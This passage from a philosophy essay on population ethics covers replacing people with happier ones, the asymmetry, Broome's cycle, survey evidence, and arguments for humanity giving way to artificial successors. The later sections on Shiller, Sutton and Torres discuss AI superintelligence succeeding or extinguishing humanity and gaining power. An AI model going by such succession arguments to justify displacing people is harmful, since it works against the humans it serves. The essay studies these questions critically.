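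Chappell replied that we should distinguish how we feel afterwards from what we have reason to do beforehand. Once both children are growing up, we have as much reason to be glad that one was born as that the other was saved. Before we choose, only one of them exists for us to care about. This is a fair answer, but the reader's case also gets much of its force from using a newborn, who, as McMahan argued, has only weak psychological connections to its future self. Far fewer people will be indifferent between the birth and the rescue if the child being saved is replaced with a 20-year-old.

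Another reader rejected the distinction altogether. If 100 people live for 50 years at level 10, and then either live for another 50 or die and are replaced by 100 new people who live for 50 years at the same level, both histories contain 100,000 units of well-being. This reader thought them morally identical. Chappell suggested imagining yourself in year 49 with the power to decide what happens next. When the reader wondered whether a single life might also be a series of moments in which one person stops living and another begins, Chappell answered that we would then have to think of guns as contraceptives. He accepted that they might simply have different intuitions.

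For people who share Chappell's intuition, the hybrid does better than total utilitarianism on the island. The residents lose 32,000 units and the successors gain 36,000, so any $w$ above 0.125 counts against the killing. But if the successors would live at level 20, they gain 80,000 units, and $w$ has to be above 1.5.

Enough new people can outweigh $w$, however large it is. Chappell relies on this when he argues that we have very strong reasons to prevent human extinction. Each possible future person gives us only a weak reason, but there could be so many that together these reasons are overwhelming. If weak reasons can add up in this way, enough new people can also outweigh the lives of everyone now on Earth.

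Someone could try to prevent this by making $w$ infinite, so that new lives only break ties. No number of happy children could then justify letting Ruth die. But it would then also be wrong to give anyone alive today a mild headache to ensure that humanity has a future.

### Giving new happy lives no weight

In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If that is right, the child's 720 units don't count in favour of paying for the birth, and the donor's choice depends only on the 320 units that Ruth would lose. Making the child happier or adding a million more children wouldn't change this.

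One explanation is the person-affecting view that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone. If we also assume that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, the child's life can't make the outcome better.

Like Višak's version of Singer's prior existence view, this seems to leave no objection to creating someone who will only suffer. Defenders can say that such a life is bad for the person who lives it, even if it isn't worse for them than never existing, and that this makes the outcome worse. But a happy life is presumably good for the person who lives it, so by the same reasoning it should make the outcome better. To keep Narveson's slogan, defenders have to say that misery counts against creating someone but happiness doesn't count in favour. Philosophers call this claim the asymmetry, and it is hard to explain even though it is easy to believe.

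The asymmetry rules out killing the islanders to replace them with happier people, but it can favour killing them and leaving the island empty. Suppose one in every thousand future islanders will have a terrible life, worth −400 units, and all the others will be very happy. If the hundred residents are killed, they lose 32,000 units of happiness, which equals the misery in 80 terrible lives. If more than 80,000 people would live on the island in future, killing everyone now prevents more misery than the residents would lose in happiness, and the happiness of the other future islanders doesn't count. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar claim that the asymmetry should lead us to favour human extinction, though other philosophers dispute it. So a view that rules out replacement may reintroduce the world destruction argument.

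The view that new happy lives have no weight also faces the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will exist, so they can lead to much worse lives without making anyone worse off. One example is Parfit's second woman, who could have had a healthier child by waiting. The problem is more serious when a choice affects everybody. An energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children, so after a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who wouldn't have existed under a different policy. Suppose a billion people would then have lives worth 320 units each under one policy, and a billion different people would have lives worth 720 each under another. The second policy produces 400 billion more units, but it isn't better for anyone. On this view, a slightly lower fuel bill for one person today is enough reason to choose the first.

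The island has the same problem on a smaller scale. On this view, KEEP and WAIT are equally good because they are the same for the residents and differ only in who comes next. This holds whether the next people will live at level 8, level 9 or level 1, though it may sound acceptable only in the first two cases.

### Three plans and a cycle

Broome argues against neutrality with a case that involves only one new person. Four people will have the same lives whatever happens. A fifth might never exist, might have a life worth 100 units, or might have a life worth 720. If adding a happy person is neutral, then adding her at 100 is exactly as good as not adding her, and so is adding her at 720. Adding her at 100 is therefore exactly as good as adding her at 720. But adding her at 720 is better, because it is 620 units better for her and no worse for anyone else.

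The argument assumes that if two outcomes are each exactly as good as a third, they are as good as each other. Giving up this assumption causes trouble for anyone who has to choose. Suppose that in the donor's case, fertility treatment is now free, but the couple's child will have a serious illness. The child's life will be worth 100 units without expensive medical care and 720 with it. The donor can pay for the care or for Ruth's net, but not both.

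| Plan | Ruth's remaining well-being | The child's lifetime well-being |
|---|---|---|
| NET | 320 | No child |
| NET AND CHILD | 320 | 100 |
| CHILD WITH CARE | 0 | 720 |

Someone who gives new happy lives no weight will compare the plans like this:

1. NET AND CHILD is neither better nor worse than NET, because it only adds a happy child.
2. CHILD WITH CARE is better than NET AND CHILD. The child exists in both, and gains 620 units while Ruth loses 320.
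3. NET is better than CHILD WITH CARE. Ruth gains 320 units, and the child's happiness doesn't count because in NET there is no child.

A donor choosing one step at a time can therefore start with NET, agree to the free fertility treatment because there is no objection to it, and then spend the money on the child's care because the child has more to gain than Ruth. Ruth dies, and the outcome is worse, by the donor's own view, than the one they started with. Before carrying out any of these plans, the donor can switch back to NET and repeat the steps. If the donor would pay a small fee for each improvement, somebody could keep collecting fees until the donor's money ran out.

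Perhaps adding a person is neutral in the sense that the outcomes with and without her can't be ranked, rather than that they are equally good. NET and NET AND CHILD then can't be ranked against each other, like two outcomes that differ by a life inside a critical range. Broome's fifth person is better off at 720 than at 100, but neither outcome ranks above or below the one without her. This answers his original argument, but it also means that letting Ruth die to create a happier person is no longer worse than saving her. CHILD WITH CARE is better than NET AND CHILD, so if NET were better than CHILD WITH CARE, it would also have to be better than NET AND CHILD, which this view rules out. Broome makes a similar objection and calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it cancels out a loss that ought to count.

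The other way to avoid the cycle is to say that which outcome is better depends on what else the donor could choose. For example, we could measure each person's complaint under a plan by how much worse off they are than under the available plan that is best for them. Someone who never exists has no complaint. When all three plans are available, Ruth has a complaint of 320 units under CHILD WITH CARE, the child has one of 620 under NET AND CHILD, and nobody has one under NET, so the donor should choose NET. If only NET and NET AND CHILD are available, nobody has a complaint under either, and the donor may choose either.

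A case from Pete Graham suggests that a morally permissible option can become wrong when another is added, even if you don't choose the new one. This may seem irrational, since if you prefer jam to peanut butter, finding out that there is also honey mustard shouldn't make you want peanut butter. In Graham's case, two people are drowning in a lake full of crocodiles, and you would lose a leg by jumping in. If you can save only one of them, you may jump in or do nothing. If the same sacrifice could save both, you may still do nothing, but it would be wrong to jump in and save only one.

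Graham's case concerns what people may do. It doesn't show that how good an outcome is depends on the alternatives, because we can explain the case without assuming that. Losing a leg to save two people is better than losing it to save one, and perhaps neither can be ranked against doing nothing. Anyone who uses the case to defend person-affecting views has to either give up ranking outcomes separately from choices or explain why the ranking should change with the alternatives.

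The complaint method can also fail to protect Ruth if the donor doesn't look ahead. Suppose the donor has already agreed to the free fertility treatment and the child has been born, so NET is no longer available. Of the remaining plans, CHILD WITH CARE gives Ruth a complaint of 320, while NET AND CHILD gives the child a complaint of 620, so by this method the donor should let Ruth die. To avoid this, the donor has to foresee it before agreeing to the treatment or keep counting NET as an option afterwards. Otherwise the verdict depends on when the donor chooses, even though the three plans and their outcomes are the same.

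### How people judge new lives

Philosophers often say it is intuitive that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Caviola and colleagues tested this in one of nine experiments. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to rate how much better or worse it would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. On average, participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it. Even adding a person with a neutral life was rated 4.23, slightly above "equally good".

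A second experiment, with 369 participants, used either an empty world or one with ten billion people. Participants gave a happy newcomer 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one, and an unhappy newcomer 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. Again, there was no sign of the asymmetry.

Averages like these could hide a large group who gave every happy newcomer a 4. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, suggests such people are a minority. Spears asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought that both a life full of happiness and a life full of suffering would be relevant to the decision, and 15 per cent thought that only suffering would be.

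But people don't seem to be total utilitarians either. In another of the nine experiments, about half of the 482 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 extremely happy people, at level 100, with one that also had 1,000 less happy people. They answered on a scale where 4 meant the two were equally good and higher numbers favoured the larger civilisation. When the extra people were at level 10, the average was 2.71 among participants told to follow their intuition and 3.39 among those told to reflect. When the extra people were at level 90, the averages were 4.17 and 4.48.

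This looks a little like a critical level, but a critical level can't explain the preferences about miserable civilisations. The remaining participants, who compared these, tended to prefer a civilisation with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the first group, apparently because the second group improved the average. They rejected the same idea when the researchers put it to them in general terms. When asked directly, those who had compared the happy civilisations said it was good for happy people to come into existence even if they were less happy than average.

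It's hard to know how much these answers show. The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, commissioned two evaluations of the study, and David Reinstein reports on them. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expected their judgments to depend on which other populations they could choose. The experiments didn't test for this dependence, which someone who defends person-affecting views by appealing to the available options would predict.

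The anonymous second evaluator worried that the happiness scale forced participants to think in utilitarian terms, and that some may have answered more or less at random. In one experiment, only 47 per cent noticed that two populations had the same total happiness or unhappiness. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the study, asked whether participants had thought only about the new person, and not about parents or society. The researchers had tried to make the questions clear, but agreed that participants might have misunderstood them.

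None of the nine experiments involved killing, or saving one person instead of creating another. Reinstein later searched for follow-up research and found none. *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) reports a more recent experiment on population ethics, in which each participant made allocations under three treatments. But no published experiment seems to have tested what people think about killing someone and creating a happier replacement. A simple test would give different groups the same numbers, such as Ruth's 320 units and the child's 720, and vary only whether Ruth dies of malaria, a donor fails to save her, or somebody kills her.

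The answers might well differ. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people required a higher proportion of happiness to push a button that would create a population than to call such a population good overall. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap.

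## Humanity giving way to happier successors without killing

Happier beings could also replace humanity without anyone dying early. Suppose that everyone now alive lives a full life, but instead of having more children, people create artificial beings who are happier than any human has been. The last human dies of old age in a little over a century, leaving only the successors. This is the island's WAIT option on a planetary scale. The successors can end up just as numerous and happy as they would have been after a massacre, so someone who objects only to the killing has no objection to this case. Anyone who still objects must think that the later world lacks something, or that its connection with ours matters.

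Tännsjö doesn't object to humanity giving way to happier successors. In a 2016 Swedish newspaper article, which Knutsson translates in part, he says it is good that old people step down for newcomers who see the world with fresh eyes. He then asks why "we" shouldn't also step down for newcomers who could be wiser and more peaceful than humans, with a greater appetite for life and a better chance of surviving threats to their existence. He guesses that genetically improved people would come first and artificial intelligences later, and he imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot.

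In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) tests whether the species itself matters. He thinks his early death would be bad because he would miss many happy years. He then supposes that he is also the last human, and that the species replacing his is happier, more intelligent and physically smaller, so it needs fewer resources. He doesn't think being the last human would make his death any worse, because he wants to preserve happiness, no matter who has it. He still cares about extinction, and argues in the same paper that we should put up with a global despotism if that is what it takes to survive climate change.

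The example usefully separates the end of a species from the end of a life, but by the time only one human is left, humanity has no future whether he dies today or in thirty years. It isn't surprising, then, that his being the last seems to add nothing. People who regret the extinction will regret the decision, generations earlier, to stop having children.

Tännsjö's theory doesn't require a peaceful succession either. In an appendix that he cut from the published paper, Knutsson reports that Tännsjö thinks a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, if there are no bad side effects. A total utilitarian has to count every year of waiting for happier successors as a loss. With the island's figures and eight billion people instead of a hundred, the loss from letting everyone live out their lives would be 320 billion units.

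### Shiller's argument

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a fuller argument for stepping aside, which goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
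3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and they would support much better lives if we spent them on artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
6. So once we can create such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

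Shiller means something less sinister by "engineer" than the word suggests. He says his argument doesn't justify forcing anyone, and that nobody has to commit suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, or one generation could have only artificial offspring. He says this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but he doesn't say that people have a duty to do it or that anyone should stop them from having children.

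The first premise is an assumption about technology and the philosophy of mind. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created conscious minds, but says this does not affect the moral question. The doubt still matters a great deal to anyone who has to decide. Suppose the human future would contain 100 units of well-being and the artificial one 200, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the artificial beings feel nothing. The artificial future's expected total is then 120, which is still more than 100. A total utilitarian who goes by expected totals should therefore prefer it, and accept a 40 per cent chance that (leaving animals aside) nobody on Earth ever feels anything again.

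The third premise contains most of the argument's moral content. Shiller defends it by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. He then argues that it's hard to accept this principle and reject his own. When our choices determine who will exist, we don't raise or lower any particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between a group with more well-being and a group with less, so a rule against choosing less is also a rule in favour of choosing more. It therefore doesn't help to say that we must not lower future well-being but needn't raise it.

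He adds that almost every important policy has some bad effects in the distant future. If harms to future people counted and benefits didn't, we could hardly justify any policy.

We can accept the principle about harm without accepting Shiller's. Severe climate change would leave people hungry, sick and homeless, and a life can go badly in those ways whatever the alternative was. We could have a duty to spare future people such conditions without having a duty to make decent lives as good as possible. Preventing hunger could still outweigh the harms a policy does, so this view doesn't rule out every policy. On this view, it is wrong to leave people at level 1 when they, or others in their place, could have been at level 8, but people at level 8 don't have to make way for successors at level 9. The drawback is that the view also permits choosing level 8 when level 20 would require no greater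 sacrifice.

Shiller considers other reasons for keeping humans. One is that struggle and failure give human lives depth. He replies that we could build suitable obstacles into artificial lives, and that evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Another is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. He expects this to be harder than starting again, because nobody designed human bodies to be repaired, and he adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

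The third reason is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could go on living in small communities. But if those communities use almost no resources, ending them would free almost none, so his argument supports a much smaller humanity far better than it supports extinction. A surviving human population would also be some insurance in case the artificial beings feel nothing.

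### Who would have to agree?

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a case in which almost all humans have accepted utilitarianism and filled the universe. Someone then invents a way to replace humans with beings who have greater well-being. There is no room for both, so utilitarianism seems to imply that the humans should replace themselves voluntarily. Wei Dai wanted a case in which people couldn't appeal to doubts about the theory, or to an agreement with others who reject it.

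One reader replied that if everyone agrees to the plan and accepts the consequences, an outsider who objects is putting their own views above everyone else's. Another pointed out that utilitarians also have personal preferences, so they might endorse the theory and still not want to die.

Consent matters morally, but it doesn't change the scores. On the island, KILL scores 72,000 whether the residents volunteer or somebody kills them against their will. Anyone who thinks the voluntary version is better must give weight to the transition as well as to well-being. But consent isn't enough to make the plan good. If utilitarianism is false, everyone in Wei Dai's universe dies because of a philosophical mistake. We might think their deaths a catastrophe even if we had no right to stop them.

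The words "almost all" also leave out the hardest cases, because a majority can't consent to death on behalf of a minority who reject utilitarianism, and parents can't consent to it for their children. Shiller's version avoids this problem because a couple can decide not to have children without asking anyone else. But they can only decide for themselves. Suppose 1 per cent of eight billion people refuse to take part, and each couple among them raises three children, who do the same. This group starts at 80 million and grows by half each generation, so it exceeds eight billion within twelve generations, or about 360 years.

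Voluntary extinction therefore requires almost everyone to agree, and to keep agreeing for generations. Even if every couple had only one child, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to dwindle to one. People born during that time would inherit a plan they had never accepted, though they could abandon it.

To finish sooner, somebody would have to pressure those who refuse. This might happen even without a ban on having children, since humans may be unable to afford families if the successors own most of the land and energy. Nobody would have killed anyone, but it would be odd to call the extinction voluntary.

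### What the last humans would lose

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. The first doesn't count because people who never exist can't reject anything. On this view, the only objection to a peaceful succession is its effect on existing people.

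Humanity's end might affect the last generation a good deal. Handfield's *A good exit* discusses the philosopher James Lenman's comparison between learning that humanity will soon end and learning that you can't have the children you had hoped for. Many people also work on things they expect others to continue, such as a science or a political movement, and the last generation would know that nobody would.

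The philosopher Samuel Scheffler goes further. He asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He thinks much of what we now do would come to seem pointless. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us, in a specific sense, than our own, because losing it would be a greater threat to our ability to value anything else. If he is right, Shiller's fifth premise is doubtful, because extinction would deprive the last generations of much of what makes their lives worth living.

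Handfield thinks this is the strongest kind of reason to prolong the species, but that it applies mainly to people close to the end. Humanity will die out eventually, so some generation has to be the last, and from an impartial point of view it makes no obvious difference which. But delay always helps the generation that would otherwise have been last, and it doesn't make the new last generation worse off, because those people would not otherwise have existed. Each generation therefore has a reason to put off the end.

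But Shiller says that the last humans needn't feel lonely or despairing, because they would have their artificial offspring for company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us what he calls a collective afterlife, in which human-like lives continue after we die.

On Scheffler's account, how bad this replacement would be for us depends on what the successors care about. They might continue our mathematics and music, though they would have little use for our cancer research. It would be much worse for us if they were blissfully happy but took no interest in anything we had done, even if they had just as much well-being. A score that counts only their well-being would be the same in both cases, because the cases differ in how the successors' lives are connected with ours.

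Some people also want human children and grandchildren, and a robot that finishes their work wouldn't satisfy that desire. Shiller allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may give them the final say. If so, his argument can support asking them to give up having children, but not overriding them if they refuse.

### What the world would lose

Suppose nobody minds that humanity is ending. The last humans are content, they all chose not to have children, and they like their successors. Some philosophers would still think there was a reason to keep humanity going.

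Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A town with a fine medieval church, for example, might refuse to demolish it to build a slightly finer one. Cohen holds that we can value something as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. He thinks we can also value it because of its special relation to us.

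Cohen's argument is clearly a reason not to kill anyone to make room for someone happier. It is harder to apply when everyone lives out a full life, because no particular person is destroyed. The species does end, along with its languages and customs, so anyone who uses the argument here has to say that these are valuable in themselves. Cohen's bias also has limits. It could be a reason not to make way for successors at level 8.01 when humans are at level 8, but Shiller's successors would have significantly better lives than ours.

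*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers the view that humanity has final value (value for its own sake). If so, we can have a reason to keep humanity going without having a reason to create as many happy people as possible. This would explain why someone might care a great deal about extinction but not at all about whether the population is eight billion or nine.

We then need to know what counts as humanity. *'Humanity'*, a paper on what the word refers to, says that Frick raises this question at the end of his article but doesn't give a positive answer. If humanity is a biological species, artificial successors can't continue it. If it is more like a civilisation, artificial successors who inherit enough of it might continue it. Frick's reason could then favour successors who carry on our culture, for example by reading our books, even if other successors would be happier.

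Such views must also weigh this extra value against well-being, and *Why prevent human extinction?* argues that they can't plausibly do so. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000 units in addition to anyone's well-being. A human future whose well-being adds up to −900 would then be better than a peaceful end to humanity, and billions of people might have to lead miserable lives for the sake of the species. Someone could reply that humanity is valuable only while it flourishes. That avoids the miserable future but leaves open how much of the successors' happiness we should give up to keep a flourishing humanity.

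A consequentialist can also try to explain Cohen's intuition without his conservatism. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that historical significance can make something valuable for its own sake. A perfect copy of the medieval church would look the same but lack the original's history. Similarly, a human village in the year 3000 would continue something hundreds of thousands of years old, while a village of newly designed beings would not, even if they were just as happy. To count this value, we have to look at the history as well as the end state.

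### Is this just bias?

Shiller suspects that we resist his conclusion because we are attached to our own existence. He says that such attachments also lead people to favour their own sex, race or species, and asks us to set them aside. His suspicion has some merit, since most people would probably be calmer about the end of another species.

We can test for partiality to humans by reversing the case, so that happy artificial beings already fill the Earth and have to decide whether to make way for slightly happier humans. Someone who thinks they should make way is either partial to humans or cares only about the total. Cohen's argument supports the artificial beings because they are the ones who exist, so it favours the status quo rather than our species.

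It's also unclear whom we would be treating unfairly. A racist employer wrongs the applicants he rejects because of their race, but if we have children instead of creating artificial beings, those beings never exist and nobody misses out. A total utilitarian will answer that the loss of the happiness they would have had still matters. That is a reason to accept the total view, but it doesn't show that people who reject it are prejudiced. The charge of bias is much stronger once the artificial beings exist. If they can suffer and flourish as we can, and we keep resources from them only because they are made of silicon, we are treating them unfairly.

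Another explanation is that attachment itself gives us a reason to keep things. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to things that are part of our lives, and that breaking these attachments is painful. This gives us a reason to prefer something that somebody is attached to over something that nobody is. But this reason might not protect humanity for long, because children who grew up among artificial beings could become just as attached to them as to other people, and might not mind if humans slowly disappeared. We would then have a reason to make the change gradually, but perhaps no reason to refuse it.

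### Artificial successors in the current debate

Some researchers now expect succession to happen whether or not anyone chooses it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that nobody can stop the research because nobody runs the world from a single point of view. He also argued that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton said we can choose whether to regard our successors as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

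This is mostly a prediction, and it doesn't follow that succession would be good, or that the people who lose power would survive it. Sutton also said in the interview that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on people. It's hard to see how the change could be voluntary if the prediction is right, since a succession that nobody can prevent will also happen to the people who say no.

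In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks whether it would be bad if an AI far more capable than humans, with values that conflict with ours, caused our extinction. Torres compares three kinds of view. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if something about how it happens is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, such as future happiness or the continuation of our projects. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

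People who hold any of the three views can condemn an AI that kills everyone. On an equivalence view, the only objection is to the deaths, so there is no objection to a painless extinction that everyone has freely chosen. On a further-loss view, there can be objections to both. A pro-extinctionist can welcome a world without humans and still think that nobody may kill people to bring it about, just as someone can think it would be better if a rich man's money went to the poor without thinking that anyone may rob him.

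A person who hopes for artificial successors may or may not accept violence. Shiller says his argument doesn't justify forcing succession on people who don't want it. A strict total utilitarian can't rule out forced succession in principle. On that theory, an AI's motives for killing matter no more than those of the dictator who kills out of hatred, because only the resulting well-being counts. If the AI's creations felt nothing, the killing would count as a disaster.

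### How people judge extinction

Experiments on extinction suggest that killing can distract people from the loss of future generations. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought extinction was the worst outcome, but most also thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying was bigger than the difference between 80 per cent and everyone dying. They didn't seem to think that losing all future generations made extinction uniquely bad.

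When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, a larger share of participants thought that the step from 80 per cent to everyone was the bigger one. The researchers concluded that many people focus more on the immediate deaths and suffering than on the long-term consequences. When participants learned that humanity would otherwise have a utopian future, most of them thought extinction was uniquely bad.

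The sterility version is close to a peaceful succession, except that it is involuntary and leaves no successors. To find out what people think about successors, researchers could tell one group that everyone becomes sterile and the Earth is left empty, a second that happy artificial beings take humanity's place, and a third that the newcomers are happy humans from a distant planet with no connection to anyone on Earth. If people minded the artificial beings but not the distant humans, they would probably be objecting to the end of the species. If they minded both, they might care more about the end of their own families and projects.

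## Killing one person to prevent five killings

Total utilitarianism gives killing no weight of its own, and one obvious repair is to add some. Suppose a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Sen's culmination outcome contains one death if the doctor operates and five if the doctor doesn't. His comprehensive outcome also includes the killing, so we can score the operation as worse. If each death scores −1 and each killing adds a further −10, killing the patient scores −11 and letting the five die scores −5, so the doctor should leave the patient alone.

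Now suppose that five gunmen are each about to kill someone, and Maria can stop them only by killing an innocent bystander. This time both outcomes include killings. If $k$ is the full cost of a killing, including the death, Maria's killing scores $-k$ and the gunmen's killings score $-5k$, so killing the bystander scores higher. Increasing $k$ only gives Maria more reason to kill, because the difference between the two scores is $4k$.

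Nozick called this sort of view a "utilitarianism of rights". *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) explains that it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but aims to minimise violations of rights rather than maximise happiness. A side constraint, by contrast, limits what Maria may do in pursuit of any goal, even reducing the number of killings. So she may not shoot the bystander, and five people die instead of one.

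The rule can look irrational because it treats killing as terrible yet requires Maria to choose the outcome with more of it. Nozick answered that side constraints reflect the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may sacrifice them for other purposes without their consent. This answer doesn't help the gunmen's victims, who are ends too, but it explains why the rule is about how Maria treats the bystander rather than how many people are treated that way overall.

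### Whose killing, and when

We could count only Maria's own killings. Shooting the bystander then scores $-k$ and refusing scores 0, since the gunmen's killings aren't hers. This fits the common idea that we each have a special responsibility for what we do ourselves.

It stops working when all the killings are Maria's. Suppose she knows that she will fly into a rage tonight and kill five people, and that the only way to get herself locked up in time is to kill a passer-by in front of a police officer now. She commits one killing if she does this and five if she doesn't, so the scores are $-k$ and $-5k$ again. Or suppose she poisoned five people yesterday and can save them only by killing someone for his organs. If she refuses, the five die and she has killed them. Anyone who thinks she may not kill to stop the gunmen will presumably think the same in these cases, since it would be strange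 if poisoning five people gave her a permission to kill that innocent people don't have.

The score therefore has to depend on when she acts as well as on who she is. But if it counted only the killings she commits by what she does now, she would have no reason to hand in her gun before tonight, or to warn the police about the gunmen. We can avoid this by giving some weight to all killings and a much larger penalty to the ones she would commit by acting now. Let $N$ be the number of killings in the whole history, $M$ the number Maria commits by acting now, and $c$ the extra penalty. Her score is

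$$-kN - cM.$$

Killing one person to prevent $n$ killings scores $-k-c$, and refusing scores $-nk$, so she should refuse if $c > (n-1)k$. If $n$ is 5, $k$ is 1 and $c$ is 10, killing the bystander scores −11 and refusing scores −5. The scores are the same for tonight's rage and yesterday's poison.

Oddly, this score implies that Maria should refuse to kill the bystander today but afterwards wish that she had. The extra penalty applies only to what she is doing now, so it disappears once the killing is in the past. If she looks back next week, a history in which she killed the bystander scores −1 and one in which she refused scores −5.

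### Rewriting any theory as a ranking

Maria's score follows a general recipe, which Brown quotes from the philosopher James Dreier. We take the features of an act that are morally relevant according to a theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over everything else. Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies it to the view that acts are wrong because God forbids them. We rank outcomes in which the agent keeps the Ten Commandments above those in which the agent breaks one, and then tell everyone to bring about the highest-ranking outcome they can. The new theory forbids the same acts as the original, but for a different reason.

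The same entry has a milder version of Maria's problem, in which Abe can stop two other people from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are presumably worse than one, so including acts in the outcome isn't enough. Sen and others have dealt with such cases by letting the ranking vary from person to person, so that Abe can rank his own broken promise as worse than two of other people's. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible theory can be expressed this way.

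*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* asks whether we should rewrite theories like this, supposing that we can. Dreier's reason for doing so was that people who reject consequentialism seem to be saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. The rewriting lets them avoid saying it. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, replies that the rewriting also removes what made consequentialism attractive. Its appeal came from judging acts by their outcomes, so that killing and letting die are on a par. Ranking killing below letting die abandons that idea. I think he is right. Maria's killing lowers the score by 10 extra units only because we chose the number to make the killing wrong.

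Brown shows that the recipe also has limits. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones that rank highest. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

1. Agent neutrality: if different people had to choose between the same worlds, the same choices would be right for all of them.
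2. No moral dilemmas: in every choice, at least one option is right.
3. Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the second is wrong in every choice where the first is available.

One half of the proof constructs a ranking from these conditions. Call $y$ at least as good as $x$ if it is right to choose $y$ when $x$ is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, we can rank every pair, and because of agent neutrality, everyone gets the same ranking. We still have to rule out cycles. Suppose $y$ is at least as good as $x$, and $z$ is at least as good as $y$, but $z$ is worse than $x$. When all three are available, $z$ is wrong by dominance, because $x$ is available. If $y$ were right, dominance would make $z$ wrong whenever $y$ was available, so $z$ couldn't be at least as good as $y$. So $y$ is wrong too, and by the same reasoning, so is $x$. Then no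 option is right, which the second condition excludes.

Some familiar theories violate each condition. Theories with absolute rights lead to dilemmas if those rights can conflict. A theory violates dominance if, for example, it lets us choose any outcome with at least 80 per cent of the greatest available well-being. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, choosing the 80 is wrong because it is less than 96, which is 80 per cent of 120. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the 80 becomes permissible, although the 100 was available both times. The complaint method for the donor's three plans also violates dominance, because NET rules out NET AND CHILD only when CHILD WITH CARE is also available.

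Side constraints violate agent neutrality. If Maria commits a murder in one world and a gunman commits it in another, then under these constraints each should choose the world where the other person is the murderer. Someone could try to capture this in a single ranking of pairs, each consisting of a world and a person in it. Brown replies that there will never be exactly one such ranking. Nobody chooses between being Maria in one world and being a gunman in another, so we can reverse comparisons between different people's pairs without changing what anyone should do.

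This last result is a problem only for people who hoped to say that we all share the goal of making the world as good as possible. Brown thinks that agent-relative views give each of us something different to maximise, not that they are incoherent. Maria needs only a ranking of her own options to decide what to do. Violations of dominance are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a score, because they leave even one person at one time without a fixed ranking.

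### Should anyone else want Maria to kill?

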